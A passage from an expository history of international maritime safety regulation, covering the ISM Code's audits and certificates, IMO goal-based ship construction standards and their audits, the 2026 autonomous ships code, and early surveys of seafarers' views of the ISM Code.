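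Section 12 requires the company to audit itself, on board and ashore, at least every twelve months, with up to three months' grace in exceptional circumstances. The auditors must be independent of the work they audit unless the company is too small for this to be practical. Managers must correct faults found in their own areas in a "timely" way, but the Code does not define "timely".

### Amendments, and a new hazard without one

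IMO has changed the Code less than most of its other rules. The European Maritime Safety Agency's table *ISM Code / Amendment Status* lists five sets of amendments up to 2013, two of which altered only the certificate forms.

The 2000 amendments, in force from July 2002, added much of the detail of the checking system. IMO's *Adoption of Amendments to the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2000) added checklists to section 7 and rewrote the rules on certificates. The original Code had five short paragraphs on certification and did not define a non-conformity.

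The best-known change was adopted in December 2008 and took effect in July 2010. The 1993 text required companies to "establish safeguards against all identified risks". The new text requires them to assess all identified risks to their ships, personnel and the environment, and to establish "appropriate" safeguards. *Guidance on the Revised ISM Code Clause 1.2.2.2*, published by the American classification society ABS, describes this as the first formal requirement to assess risks, though it only made explicit what the Code already implied. That is hard to dispute, since choosing a sensible safeguard requires some judgement of the risk. In practice, the change gave auditors a document to ask for. The new wording also allows a company to decide that a small risk needs no new precaution, which the old wording, read literally, did not. IMO prescribed no method of assessment, and the duty does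 not cover hazards that nobody in the company has identified. The same amendments set the twelve-month limit between internal audits.

Amendments adopted in June 2013, which took effect in January 2015, addressed two ways in which a company could meet only the letter of the older text. A company must now crew each ship well enough for every aspect of safe operation, where previously it had only to provide qualified people. If it contracts out parts of its safety work, for example to a crewing agency, it must check periodically that the contractor does the work as the Code requires. European governments had raised both subjects, along with the rules on interim certificates, in a paper published by the Council of the EU.

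IMO dealt with cyberattacks without amending the Code. In June 2017 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted resolution MSC.428(98), which encouraged flag states to ensure that companies addressed cyber risks in their safety management systems by the first annual check of each company's certificate after 1 January 2021. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Maritime cyber risk management incorporated into the ISM Code* treats this as part of the existing duty to assess risks, so companies must handle a cyber risk like any other. Lloyd's Register told its customers that from January 2021 auditors would check whether safety management systems covered cyber risks and record any gap in the audit report.

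This is the flexibility that supporters of management rules promise. IMO did not have to negotiate technical standards that hackers would have made obsolete, and companies had three and a half years to prepare. But the resolution called only for companies to address the risk "appropriately", and an auditor with a seafaring background may lack the expertise to judge whether a ship's network is secure.

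### The certificates

A company holds a Document of Compliance as proof that it complies with the Code, and each of its ships carries a Safety Management Certificate. Both are issued by the flag state, by a recognized organization acting for it, or by another SOLAS government at its request. The table gives the rules in the consolidated Code and IMO's 2023 guidelines.

| Certificate | Holder | Longest validity | Basis for issue | Later checks |
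|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document of Compliance | The company, for named types of ship | 5 years | Audit of the office; three months' operation of the system ashore and on one ship of each type | Every year, within three months of the anniversary |
| Safety Management Certificate | One ship | 5 years | Audit on board; three months' evidence that the system works there | At least one, normally between the second and third anniversaries |
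| Interim Document of Compliance | A new company, or one adding a type of ship | 12 months | A system that meets the basic objectives, and plans to meet the full Code in time | Full audit before expiry |
| Interim Safety Management Certificate | A new ship, or one that changes company or flag | 6 months, with 6 more in special cases | Key parts of the system in place; officers familiar with it | Internal audit planned within three months; full audit before expiry |

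Interim certificates exist because a new company has no record for an auditor to examine. They allow a ship to trade based on plans, when its crew may be least familiar with the system. With one intermediate check in a five-year cycle, a ship can also go up to three years between outside audits.

Auditors grade their findings. A non-conformity is an observed situation in which objective evidence shows that the company or ship has not met a requirement. It is major if it seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and needs immediate correction, or if the company has not implemented a requirement of the Code systematically. People in the industry call other non-conformities minor, though the Code does not use the word. The 2000 wording joined the two criteria for a major non-conformity with "and includes", so one could argue that an auditor had to find both. The 2008 amendments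 replaced this with "or".

The company decides how to correct a minor non-conformity and should normally finish within three months. Under IMO's *Procedures Concerning Observed ISM Code Major non-conformities* (2002), a ship with a major non-conformity should not sail until the flag state or recognized organization has downgraded the finding, which it may do once it is satisfied that effective corrective action is under way. This can take only a few hours if the company produces a convincing plan. The company then has up to three months to complete the work, and at least one more audit must confirm the result.

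Withdrawing a certificate is the heaviest sanction. The flag state should withdraw a Document of Compliance if the company does not request its annual check or if there is evidence of major non-conformities, and every Safety Management Certificate that depends on it is then also withdrawn. A company with fifty ships could lose the right to operate all of them because of a failure in one office. Neither the company nor a ship that has lost its certificate because of a major non-conformity may then be given an interim certificate. They must pass an audit as thorough as the first one, and the new certificate keeps the old expiry date, so they gain no extra time. Withdrawal is so severe that it is hard to use for ordinary failings, and a regulator will usually prefer a corrective plan.

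Both a ship's flag state and the ports it visits are supposed to stop it from trading without valid certificates. Britain's draft *Merchant Shipping ISM Code Regulations* of 2026 would forbid a company to operate a British ship without a Document of Compliance, and forbid the ship to begin a voyage without a Safety Management Certificate. Abroad, port inspectors ask for both documents, and IMO's 2002 procedures list detention as one way to enforce the withdrawal of a certificate. This gives the Code far more force than the guidelines of 1989 and 1991 had. However, the sanction applies to ships that lack valid certificates, so its value depends on how carefully certificates are issued.

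### What auditors look for, and who pays them

An audit begins when the company applies for one. Under IMO's 2023 guidelines, the flag state or recognized organization names a lead auditor, who reads the safety management manual and postpones the audit if the documented system is inadequate. The auditor then studies accident reports and port inspectors' findings and agrees a plan with the company. After an opening meeting with senior managers, the audit team interviews staff, examines records and, "where necessary", watches people at work. It grades its findings, discusses them with managers and writes a report. An auditor needs at least five years' relevant experience and four training audits.

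Because observation is optional, a complete audit can consist of conversations and paperwork. The guidelines also limit what an auditor may conclude. They advise flag states not to add detailed criteria of their own, because companies would then copy other people's solutions instead of working out what suited their ships. They also say that a system's ability to achieve its general safety objectives "cannot be determined beyond whether the safety management system complies" with the Code. This is reasonable as law, since a company needs to know what it will be judged on, but an auditor who thinks a company unsafe must find a requirement that it has broken. It also gives a cautious auditor little reason to check anything beyond the documents.

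Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, by contrast, has kept direct responsibility for auditing British ships and companies, according to *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations* (2026). It may delegate the company audit when British ships form only a small part of a fleet under several flags, but never if the fleet includes a passenger ship. Partly because its auditors may not visit a ship again for up to three years, they normally require the crew to carry out an emergency drill during a shipboard audit, which is much harder to fake than a drill log.

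Many flag states delegate the work instead. This solves the problem that Greece raised in 1992, because a flag state with no staff near a company's office can rely on a classification society with surveyors in most large ports. It creates another problem, since the company applies for the audit, pays for it and can usually choose among the organizations its flag accepts. The same society often also classifies the company's ships, and that work is worth much more than the audit fee. An auditor who raises a major non-conformity delays a ship and annoys a client. If the auditor lets it pass, probably nothing will happen for years, and any accident that follows will be hard to trace to one lenient audit.

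The flag state should correct this by supervising the organizations it appoints, but it also competes for ships, and the benefits of strict supervision go mainly to crews, passengers and coastal states elsewhere. A company that dislikes its auditor may be able to change its classification society as well as its flag. The rules against interim certificates apply only after a certificate has been withdrawn, so an owner who leaves before that can get an interim certificate and a new auditor.

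None of this proves that delegated audits are lax. A society can lose its reputation, and eventually a flag state's authorization, if its clients' ships keep being detained. Good owners want an audit that finds faults, and the societies know ships better than most governments do. IMO also has a mandatory code for recognized organizations and requires any body that certifies companies to keep its consultants independent of its auditors. But the rule still allows one organization to earn money from both services.

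Even the shipowners' association, the International Chamber of Shipping, accepts that supervision could be better. In its *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026), it suggested that flag states periodically verify the work of the organizations they appoint. It also asked that auditors keep strictly to the Code's explicit requirements, which would stop them from inventing extra rules but would also make it harder to challenge a company whose documents are in order.

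### A faulty door light, from report to audit

Suppose a company has five ferries with the same equipment, and the bow-door indicator on the bridge of one sometimes shows "closed" while the door is open. SOLAS has required such indicators since 1989, so an inspector who noticed the fault could order a repair without mentioning the ISM Code. Under its safety management system, the company is also supposed to find out why the indicator failed and whether the same could happen on the other four ferries.

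An officer has to notice that the door's indicator light is faulty and report it. A report would mean a form, questions from the office and perhaps blame for having sailed with the fault before. On a busy route the crew may find it easier to send a sailor to look at the door before each departure, and this works well enough that after a month nobody thinks of the light as broken. If the officer says nothing, every later step fails because the office doesn't know about the fault.

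If the report does go ashore, someone has to decide what kind of problem it describes. The classification societies' common audit procedure (IACS, 2022) distinguishes a technical deficiency, which is a defect in the ship or its equipment, from a non-conformity. The faulty light is a technical deficiency, and a superintendent who sees only that will order a new switch and close the file. But if the crew sailed for a month without reporting a safety fault, or if the company left the indicator off its list of critical equipment, the safety management system has failed as well.

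The next step is analysis. An engineer finds that salt water has corroded the switch on the door. She also finds that the pre-departure check only confirms that the bulb lights up, so it could not have revealed the fault. The second finding matters more because it applies to all five ferries. Many investigations would stop earlier, at a conclusion such as "crew to be more vigilant", which costs no money but leaves the switch and the check as they were.

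The company should replace the switch, write a test that compares the light with the position of the door, and warn the other four ships. Until the part arrives, a sailor should confirm by radio that the door is shut, and the master should not leave the berth without that message. The designated person ashore is supposed to make sure the ship gets the money and support for this work. If sealed switches for five ferries cost more than the maintenance budget allows, the designated person can go to the directors, who may still refuse. Someone may also mark the action as complete when the company orders the part, months before anyone fits it.

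An internal auditor should visit each ship within the year, and an outside auditor perhaps two years later. Either might check only that the repair record is signed. To learn whether the correction worked, the auditor would have to ask an officer to open the door and show what the light does. An auditor on a sister ship might not know about the problem.

If the test fails, the grading depends on how the crew and the company have handled the fault. If one light broke that morning and a sailor is already posted at the door, it is a technical deficiency that the crew is handling properly. If the crew has known for weeks and reported nothing, the auditor has grounds for a non-conformity. The finding should be major if the light is faulty on three ferries, the office has no reports from any of them, and masters are relying on it to sail. The ship should then stay in port until the company has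 taken effective action.

The hardest case for an auditor is a ship with no defect reports, because the records look the same whether its equipment is in excellent order or its officers have stopped recording defects. An auditor can compare the company's records with what port inspectors and class surveyors have found on the same ship. If a port inspector reported a broken indicator that the company's records don't mention, that would show that the crew does not report faults. But this check works only if an outsider has already found a defect that the crew did not report.

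## Goal-based standards, from ship structures to autonomous ships, 2002 to 2026

A well-run company can still lose a ship because its structure is too weak, as the failure of the Estonia's door locks had shown. Before 2010 SOLAS mostly left structural rules to the classification societies, so IMO had little say over hull strength. In November 2002 the Bahamas and Greece asked the IMO Council to take a larger part in setting construction standards.

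### Two tankers and the price of steel

In December 1999 the Erika, a tanker registered in Malta, broke in two in a storm off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. In November 2002 the Prestige broke up off north-western Spain and spilled roughly three times as much. Both were single-hulled, about 25 years old and certified by large classification societies. The ISM Code was already mandatory for tankers when they sank.

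The Prestige flew the Bahamian flag and had a Greek manager, so the governments behind the 2002 proposal had a direct interest in the subject. But she sank in the month the Council met, and her loss probably did more to win support for the proposal than to inspire it. The Erika had already drawn attention to the classification societies. *Quality and Safety in Shipping*, McCarthy's case study of the Erika's loss, notes that flag-of-convenience registries tended to rely on the societies to control the standards set by IMO. The European Union responded with laws that, Marine Link reported, tightened port controls, sped up the removal of single-hull tankers and put the societies' work under closer supervision. The European Commission (2000) complained that its member states used to lose interest in binding measures once the "momentum" from a tanker accident faded. A second big spill within three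 years made that less likely and gave IMO a reason to act before Europe acted alone.

The worry about new ships was partly about commercial pressure on classification societies, which compete for shipyards' orders. Steel is a large part of the cost of a tanker, so a society that requires more of it may lose the contract to one whose rules allow thinner plates. Better computer analysis let designers use smaller safety margins, and many owners came to believe that new ships were lighter and less durable than old ones. It is hard to know how much competition was to blame, because more accurate calculation can also lead to thinner plates.

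The societies were already working on common requirements through their international association, IACS, which prepared uniform minimum scantlings (the dimensions of plates and beams) and uniform corrosion allowances. Its chairman, Igor Ponomarev, told Marine Link that the corrosion work drew on more than half a million sets of data and had begun in 1995, before the calls for stronger ships. In December 2005 IACS adopted Common Structural Rules for oil tankers and bulk carriers, which its members applied from April 2006. Members could then no longer attract orders for these ships by requiring less steel than the common rules. IMO's own standards first applied to new ships ten years later.

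A standard for new ships was also an imperfect response to the two accidents, because the Erika and the Prestige were old ships that broke up after years of corrosion and repairs. When IMO took up the proposal in 2004, many flag states wanted it to cover operation and maintenance too, according to Marine Link's *New Standards for Ship Construction*. The standards IMO eventually adopted require designs that make maintenance easier, but they assume that the owner will do the work.

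### Five tiers and one number

The Maritime Safety Committee began technical work in May 2004, using a five-tier structure that the Bahamas, Greece and IACS had proposed. Through IACS, the classification societies thus helped design the system that IMO meant to use to oversee them. In 2006 the committee limited the work, for the time being, to bulk carriers and oil tankers.

| Tier | What it contains | Who writes it |
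|---|---|---|
| I. Goals | High-level objectives | IMO |
| II. Functional requirements | Criteria that the detailed rules must satisfy | IMO |
| III. Verification of conformity | The procedure for checking detailed rules against tiers I and II | IMO; auditors apply it and the Maritime Safety Committee decides |
| IV. Rules and regulations | Detailed requirements for design and construction | For ship structures, mainly classification societies; national governments and IMO may also write them |
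| V. Industry practices and standards | Codes and quality systems for shipbuilding, maintenance, training and so on | Industry bodies, societies and shipyards |

The committee adopted the first three tiers in May 2010 through resolution MSC.287(87), IMO's *International Goal-Based Ship Construction Standards for Bulk Carriers and Oil Tankers*. This was the first time that the organization would set standards for ship construction, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC), 87th session* (2010). The resolution's goal is that ships should be "safe and environmentally friendly, when properly operated and maintained", for a specified design life, both when intact and in specified conditions of damage. "Safe" here means that a ship has enough strength, integrity and stability to minimize the risk that structural failure will sink it or cause pollution.

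Fifteen functional requirements follow. The design life must be at least 25 years, and designers must assume the sea conditions of the North Atlantic, among the roughest on any major trade route. The hull must resist buckling, yielding (permanent bending or stretching) and fatigue. After a collision, grounding or flooding, it must still be strong enough to withstand the waves. Each part needs extra thickness to allow for corrosion, and a crack or dent in one stiffener must not make the whole panel collapse. Other requirements cover construction quality, surveys in the shipyard, access for inspectors, ergonomics, recycling and the openness of the design process, subject to intellectual property rights.

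The 25-year design life is the only figure in the requirements, which otherwise rely on words such as "adequate", "suitable" and "sufficient". Under IMO's general principles, goal-based standards should be broad and long-lasting but also "specific enough in order not to be open to differing interpretations", which is hard to achieve in one sentence about hull strength. The design life and the North Atlantic conditions matter most in practice because they determine how long the ship must last and which waves it must survive. Engineers can calculate most of the loads from these.

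### Fatigue, from the goal to the weld

Metal fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. The tier I goal covers it only in general terms, as a kind of structural failure. At tier II, functional requirement II.4 requires a design fatigue life no shorter than the ship's design life, so at least 25 years, in North Atlantic conditions. This is more specific, but a designer still can't tell from it how thick to make a plate.

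The method comes at tier IV, in the societies' rules. It starts from a curve, based on laboratory tests, that gives the number of load cycles *N* a welded detail can stand at a stress range *S*. In simple form *N* = *K*/*S*ᵐ, where *K* depends on the type of joint and *m* is about 3 for welded steel. Doubling the stress range therefore cuts the life to an eighth. Since a ship meets waves of many sizes, the designer estimates how many cycles *n*ᵢ she will see at each stress range *S*ᵢ, divides each by the number *N*ᵢ that would cause failure, and adds up the results:

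*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ

The detail passes if *D* is no more than 1. A ship meets about a hundred million waves in 25 years. If a yard went from designing for 20 years to designing for 25, every *n*ᵢ would rise by a quarter, and the stress ranges would have to fall by about 7% to keep *D* the same, since the cube root of 20/25 is about 0.93. The yard could do this with thicker plate or a better-shaped joint.

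The rules then specify which details to check, such as the corners of the cargo hatches in a bulk carrier's deck, where stress concentrates. They also specify which curve to use for each kind of joint and how much to reduce the calculated life where corrosion can attack the steel.

IMO's auditors examined changes to this part of the rules in 2018 and recorded a non-conformity. In its *Corrective/Improvement Action Plans submitted in response to the findings* (2018), IACS accepted the finding in principle and promised to analyse more ships, covering a wider range of sizes and hatch-corner designs. It also promised to report how its changed curve for corrosive conditions affected a sample of structural details. These remedies suggest that the auditors had found too little evidence that the new fatigue rules were sound, rather than evidence that they were unsafe.

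The calculation also assumes that the plates are well aligned and decently welded, which is a matter for tier V. IACS has a recommended quality standard for shipbuilding, but its rules let yards use others. At the first audit, in 2015, the auditors found no criteria for deciding whether an alternative standard kept the ship equally safe. IACS had first told them that other standards would presumably be at least as strict, and later that each classification society would decide for itself. Whether a ship achieved the fatigue life that governments had agreed could therefore depend on how its classification society judged the shipyard's tolerances.

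### Private rules under public audit

In *IMO goal based ship construction standards for tankers and bulk carriers (GBS)*, a circular for the Croatian Register of Shipping, Begović (2010) compares two ways to protect people at the edge of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires that people be prevented from falling over. Begović favours letting innovators choose how to meet the goal, because they know a new design better than any regulator.

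For ship structures, the freedom to choose how to meet IMO's goals went mostly to the classification societies. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes the standards as IMO's "rules for class rules". The societies, which are private bodies, write detailed prescriptive rules at tier IV of the standards, and auditors nominated by governments check those rules. Shipyards still have to follow them. A naval architect designing a tanker works from formulas for plate thickness, much as before 2010, and a surveyor can still check the steel with a gauge.

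This arrangement keeps the consistency of prescriptive rules and lets governments question what was once left to the societies. But it does less for innovation than the Bahamas and Greece had hoped. When a design falls outside the range that the societies' rules cover, the rules call for "special consideration". IACS told the auditors that selected experts apply established engineering principles and that the society's technical bodies then accept the result. The auditors thought this might well be true but found no common procedure to audit. Their check was therefore weakest for unusual ships, which have the most to gain from a goal-based approach.

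### What the auditors found in 2015

To have its rules verified, a classification society assesses them against the functional requirements and sends IMO the rules, the assessment and the supporting documents. A team of experts appointed by IMO then audits them. The requirement applies to oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long whose building contracts date from 1 July 2016 or later, and to any delivered from July 2020 onwards, whatever the contract date. It excludes combination carriers, which can carry either oil or dry bulk, and ore carriers.

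IACS had developed its tanker and bulk carrier rules separately, using different technical methods, and wanted to merge them before the audit. According to *Goal Based Standards (GBS)*, published by the dry bulk shipowners' association Intercargo, IMO moved the starting date from 2015 to 2016 to allow time for this. Marine Link's *Goal-Based Standards Verification Process Underway* (2014) gives the deadline for requesting verification as 31 December 2013. Twelve classification societies, all IACS members, submitted their rules, and most of the material was common to all of them.

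IACS's *Status reports addressing observations* (2018) quotes extracts from the 2015 audit. Many of its criticisms concern numbers that the societies had used for a long time without recording why:

- To calculate the strength of the whole hull at the end of its life, the rules assumed that corrosion would have used up half of the extra thickness on average. The auditors received no statistics to support this, despite the large data collection that IACS had begun in 1995. IACS replied that it had used the assumption for many years.
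- The wave data came from a recommendation that IACS had last revised in 2000 or 2001. Newer data showed higher average waves in the North Atlantic, but the auditors saw no study of what those waves would do to the loads on a ship.
- The limits for yielding and buckling rested on earlier rules and a general reference to existing ships, so the auditors could not verify that the limits would keep the structure intact.
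- Different computer programs can turn the same drawings into different stresses. The societies had compared their programs once, with similar results, but had no formal procedure for doing so regularly.

The auditors' finding on welds was more concrete. In some crack-prone places at the bottom of a bulk carrier's bulkheads, the rules let the shipyard choose between a weld through the full thickness of the plate and a cheaper one through part of it. IACS's 1997 requirement had generally called for full welds there, and its repair guidance still did. The auditors found no explanation for the weaker option. IACS changed the rule from July 2018, which is good evidence that an outside audit can improve a private rule. Most of the other action plans promised better background documents, with changes to the rules only "as considered necessary".

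Perhaps the most important criticism was the lack of feedback from real ships. The audit standard required calculated loads to be benchmarked against experiments or measurements in service, and the auditors found no such comparison. IACS answered that its rules already reflected experience because they had developed from the successful operation of ships. This is a reasonable account of how class rules develop, but it does not show how large the margin of safety is. A hull may survive because the load estimate is right, or because an error in the load happens to cancel an error in the strength. When asked in May 2015, IACS could not show that it had a procedure for collecting the data needed for the comparison.

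The Maritime Safety Committee considered the results in May 2016. InterManager (2016), the ship managers' association, reported that the committee considered all the audit reports and corrective plans together to reach one decision for all twelve societies. The committee confirmed that their rules conformed. IMO's Secretary-General, Kitack Lim, pointed out that until then IMO had had no direct oversight of the societies' structural rules.

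The committee had only six weeks left before the requirement took effect. Rejecting the common rules would have left most shipyards with no approved way to build a large tanker or bulk carrier, so the committee was never very likely to do it. The more realistic sanction was a public list of weaknesses that the societies had to report on every year.

### Ten years of follow-up

Verified rules keep their status when a society amends them, unless an audit of the changes finds a non-conformity. Auditors review the changes in three-year cycles. The 2018 review, which produced the fatigue finding, recorded a second non-conformity, on learning from experience. IACS had to clarify how reports of hull failures and lessons from construction fed into its rules, and it promised a new procedure by the end of 2019. A second review covered eleven organizations and, according to IACS's *Comments on document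 MSC 102/7/4* (2020), was carried out alongside a re-verification of DNV GL's construction rules (DNV GL is now DNV).

The auditors were stricter with the Indonesian society BKI, finding ten non-conformities when it first applied. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records that the committee accepted in May 2026 that BKI had corrected them. One delegation disagreed about the wave data. IACS had by then issued a new version of its recommendation, as the 2015 auditors had wanted, and the delegation feared that BKI was using the new data without a documented study of the consequences. It wanted the finding kept open until BKI returned to the old version. That caution is understandable, because wave data enter almost every load calculation and a milder set would allow a lighter ship. The committee asked the auditors to explain their conclusion.

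At the same session the committee approved the fourth review, which covered fourteen organizations. It confirmed that all their rules still conformed, though BKI had to correct one new non-conformity.

The benchmarking criticism of 2015 is still unresolved. IACS (2026) told the committee that, as of 28 February 2026, a project team was still comparing calculated loads with experiments and service data, the same status as in the previous year's report. The work is difficult because it requires measuring waves and stresses on ships at sea for years. But eleven years is a long time for the organizations that survey most of the world's merchant fleet, and an annual status report seems to put only mild pressure on them.

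The scope of the audits is also disputed. The auditors asked whether societies actually apply the verified rules, and whether their software applies them correctly. IACS replied in *Comments on document MSC 111/4/2* (2026) that neither question belongs in this process, because flag states already check how societies apply rules and IMO audits the flag states. IACS is right that the current guidelines cover only the rules, not their use. But its argument leaves the checking to flag states, some of which rely heavily on the societies because they lack the expertise to check a structural calculation themselves. If a program contains an error, every ship designed with it could be too weak even though the rules are sound. The committee decided to set up a working group at its December 2026 session to consider improving the guidelines.

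### The safety-level approach, and the lack of outcome data

Some governments had wanted IMO to start somewhere else. Under the rival "safety level" approach, regulators would first work out how much risk ships built to the existing rules carry, then agree how much is acceptable and judge new rules by calculating whether they stay within it. For a hull, the calculation would treat both strength and load as uncertain and require that

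P(strength < load) ≤ *p*,

where *p* is the highest acceptable chance of failure in a year. Words such as "adequate" would then have a measurable meaning. A regulator could compare a tanker with a ferry, or a familiar design with a new one, and see whether a costly requirement reduced risk by much.

Other governments preferred to rely on long experience with tankers and bulk carriers. According to Begović, they pressed for clearly quantified functional requirements, though the final text hardly provides them. The result of a risk-based calculation depends on the rarest waves and the worst-maintained ships, for which data are thinnest, and two competent teams may differ by a factor of ten. Governments would also have to say openly how many lost ships they would accept. IMO based its standards on experience and kept studying the risk-based method. In 2010 "determination of the current safety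 level" was still on its list of long-term work, so it had adopted the new standards without an agreed figure for how safe the old rules were.

There is very little evidence on whether the standards have prevented structural failures, because such failures are rare. If the standards covered 1,000 ships and the acceptable chance of a hull breaking were 1 in 10,000 per ship per year, one hull would break every ten years on average. Even if the true risk were twice as high, there would be about a 14% chance of no failures in that time. The first ships contracted under the requirement are also less than ten years old, while the Erika and the Prestige failed at around 25.

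Comparing newer ships with older ones would not show whether the standards reduced losses either. The common rules of 2006, double hulls and stricter surveys all came in before the standards applied, and any of them could explain a fall in losses. Smaller signs of trouble, such as cracks found at surveys or stresses measured on board, would be more informative and available sooner. In 2015 the auditors asked IACS to collect this kind of service data. For now, the case for the standards rests on changes like the one to the welding rule, which an engineer can recognize as an improvement without data on losses.

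### Fire, ice and new fuels

IMO had begun to use goals elsewhere before the Bahamas and Greece made their proposal. In 2000 it rewrote the SOLAS chapter on fire safety, giving each regulation a stated purpose and functional requirements. Regulation 17 allowed an owner to depart from the prescriptive rules if an engineering analysis showed that the design met the fire safety objectives and the flag state approved it. Begović calls this the first time that governments could approve a ship on that basis. The prescriptive rules remain the normal route and serve as a benchmark that makes alternatives easier to judge.

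IMO names the Polar Code and the code for ships that use gases or other low-flashpoint fuels (fuels that ignite at low temperatures) as later examples of the same method. Both took effect in January 2017. Each sets goals and functional requirements chapter by chapter, with detailed regulations under them. The Polar Code, for example, requires survival equipment to support people for the longest time a rescue is expected to take, and never less than five days. IMO wrote the detailed rules itself, so there are no private rulebooks to audit, and verification takes place ship by ship.

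The fuel code shows how hard it is to regulate by goals alone. Its detailed regulations were written for natural gas, and designers of ships using other fuels had to prove equivalent safety case by case. IMO has since been filling the gap with more specific texts. In May 2026 it approved interim guidelines for ships that use hydrogen, and others for gas carriers that burn part of their ammonia cargo. Hydrogen leaks and ignites easily, while ammonia is poisonous, so making each ship as safe as a conventional one requires very different equipment. Shipyards want to know which equipment will be approved before they sign a contract, and small flag states may not be able to judge a novel analysis. Detailed rules seem to return whenever enough people want to build the same kind of ship.

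### Ships without a crew

Autonomous ships are a harder case because much of SOLAS assumes that ships have people on board. A rule requiring a proper lookout or a crew drill has no obvious meaning on a ship without a crew. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) as resolution MSC.595(111).

The Code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies only to cargo ships, but it covers even a single function that runs autonomously or by remote control while a crew on board does everything else. Parts I and II are prescriptive and part III is goal-based. *Update on the 110th session of the IMO Maritime Safety Committee* (Lange, 2025) lists the Code's contents for marine insurers, including chapters on risk assessment, software principles, alert management and the human element, as well as traditional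 subjects such as stability and anchoring. An expert in goal-based standards reviewed part III against IMO's general guidelines before the Code was adopted.

Approval of an autonomous ship depends on a risk assessment. A human master remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene, but may do so from an office ashore. The flag state must certify the remote operations centre as well as the ship, so a centre that controls ships under several flags will need certification from each of those flag states.

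On other points the Code leaves a lot to the flag state. The state may consider the existing international training standards for people who control ships remotely, but it does not have to apply them. It may also treat a control centre on land as part of the ship's bridge. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience to judge whether this made sense. Delegations from developing countries warned that many governments lack the technical staff to oversee such ships. Since owners can choose their flag, they could favour the state with the least demanding approval.

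IMO plans to gather operating experience in an "experience-building phase" before making the Code binding. Japan is already running trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. The committee ran out of time to design the phase in May and postponed the work to December. Several governments and an industry group asked for standard reporting forms, so that results from different ships could be compared. If IMO designs the phase well, it will have a plan for collecting service data before the mandatory rules take effect, which it lacked for ship structures.

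The timetable may undermine that. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code in 2030, for entry into force in 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036, and the working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious. According to DNV, IMO can adopt the mandatory code without finishing the experience-building phase. Autonomous ships are still few and sail carefully chosen routes, so regulators will learn little from them about rare failures. But if IMO waited, more ships would enter service under national rules that differ from one flag to another.

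Cybersecurity is the next area for goal-based standards. Companies have dealt with cyber risks through their safety management systems since 2021. In June 2025 a working group of the Maritime Safety Committee concluded that any further requirements should be goal-based and include risk management, and the committee backed a voluntary code. The committee approved a road map in May 2026. IMO's Facilitation Committee, which deals with port formalities and the exchange of data between ships and shore, will lead the work, and a joint working group is due to meet in 2027.

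Verifying that a ship meets cyber goals will be harder than verifying the rules for a hull. A classification society can design for North Atlantic waves because waves do not adapt to its rules, but an attacker will look for whatever the verifier failed to test. A ship's network may also need to be verified again after every software update, far more often than the five-year cycle of a ship's certificates.

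## What surveys and fieldwork on board found about the ISM Code, 2001 to 2020

An auditor can confirm that a company has the documents the ISM Code requires, but it is harder to find out whether crews work by them. From 2001 researchers tried to find out, some with questionnaires and others by interviewing people at length or sailing with them. Findings from the questionnaires were much more favourable than those from time spent on board.

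### Two surveys and the people who did not answer

*Managing Safety at Sea* (Anderson, 2013), first submitted as a doctoral thesis in 2003, describes the first large survey of the ISM Code. In 2001 Anderson distributed more than 70,000 questionnaires through trade unions, professional journals, nautical colleges and the chaplains who visit ships in port. By the end of November he had nearly 3,000 replies. Almost 2,000 came from seafarers of at least 54 nationalities, and the rest from ship operators and outsiders such as pilots, insurers and port inspectors.

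Bhattacharya later summarized the result by saying that seafarers were more critical of the Code than managers. Many of the written comments fit that description. One British chief engineer called the Code "the biggest pile of paper eating Industrial White Wash" ever produced. But seafarers were slightly more positive than their employers about whether accidents and other incidents had fallen since 1998. More than 30% of seafarers thought incidents had fallen significantly, compared with a little under 20% of operators.

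The sharpest division was among the seafarers. About 60% of those from OECD countries, which are mostly rich, saw no definite or noticeable reduction. More than 60% of those from the Indian subcontinent and the Far East, mainly Indians and Filipinos, saw a significant one.

Anderson wondered whether the Indian and Filipino crews had given the answers they thought he wanted. Indian friends in the industry told him that politeness might explain a little of the difference, and he concluded that most respondents meant what they said. An instructor who ran a training centre in the Philippines thought age mattered as much as nationality, since many of the OECD officers were near retirement or already ashore. Both explanations are plausible, but worry about future work may also have affected the answers. Some shipowners handed out the forms on board, and some collected them through their own offices,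 so a seafarer who needed another contract from the same company had more reason to avoid a critical answer than a British captain about to retire.

The answers about reporting give some support to that suspicion. Most seafarers said that their company promoted a "no-blame" culture and that they reported nearly all accidents. But when Anderson asked why they might be reluctant to report, nearly half admitted to some reluctance even about accidents, and many who had ticked "no reluctance" also ticked reasons for it. They feared for their jobs and careers, lacked the time, or thought reporting was a waste of time. Few worried about prosecution, which Anderson had expected to be the main reason. Employers seem to have known about this, because almost two thirds of the operators believed that seafarers would be reluctant to report accidents.

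One chief mate described what could happen to those who did speak up. A gas tester had failed, and people had climbed about ten feet into a cargo tank that was unfit to enter before the smell drove them out. The crew discussed the incident at a safety meeting, as they were supposed to, and someone passed the details to the US Coast Guard. The mate received an official warning and no support from the company, lost his rank, and eventually left for another employer.

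IMO commissioned its own study in 2004. The Secretary-General appointed a group of experts from flag states, shipowners' associations, insurers, classification societies, a trade union body and universities. The group had no budget. IMO's *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005) reports 3,119 replies, of which 2,959 came from seafarers, 89 from shore staff, 39 from companies and 32 from flag states. Later accounts, including Bhattacharya's, put the total at 3,109 and report that 96 to 99% of respondents found the Code useful, but those percentages come from only the 160 respondents ashore.

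The seafarers answered different questions, but just as favourably, and hardly anyone gave a negative answer to any of them. Ninety-five percent said ships had become safer places to work, 95% described their drills as realistic, and 89% found all or most of their procedures and checklists useful.

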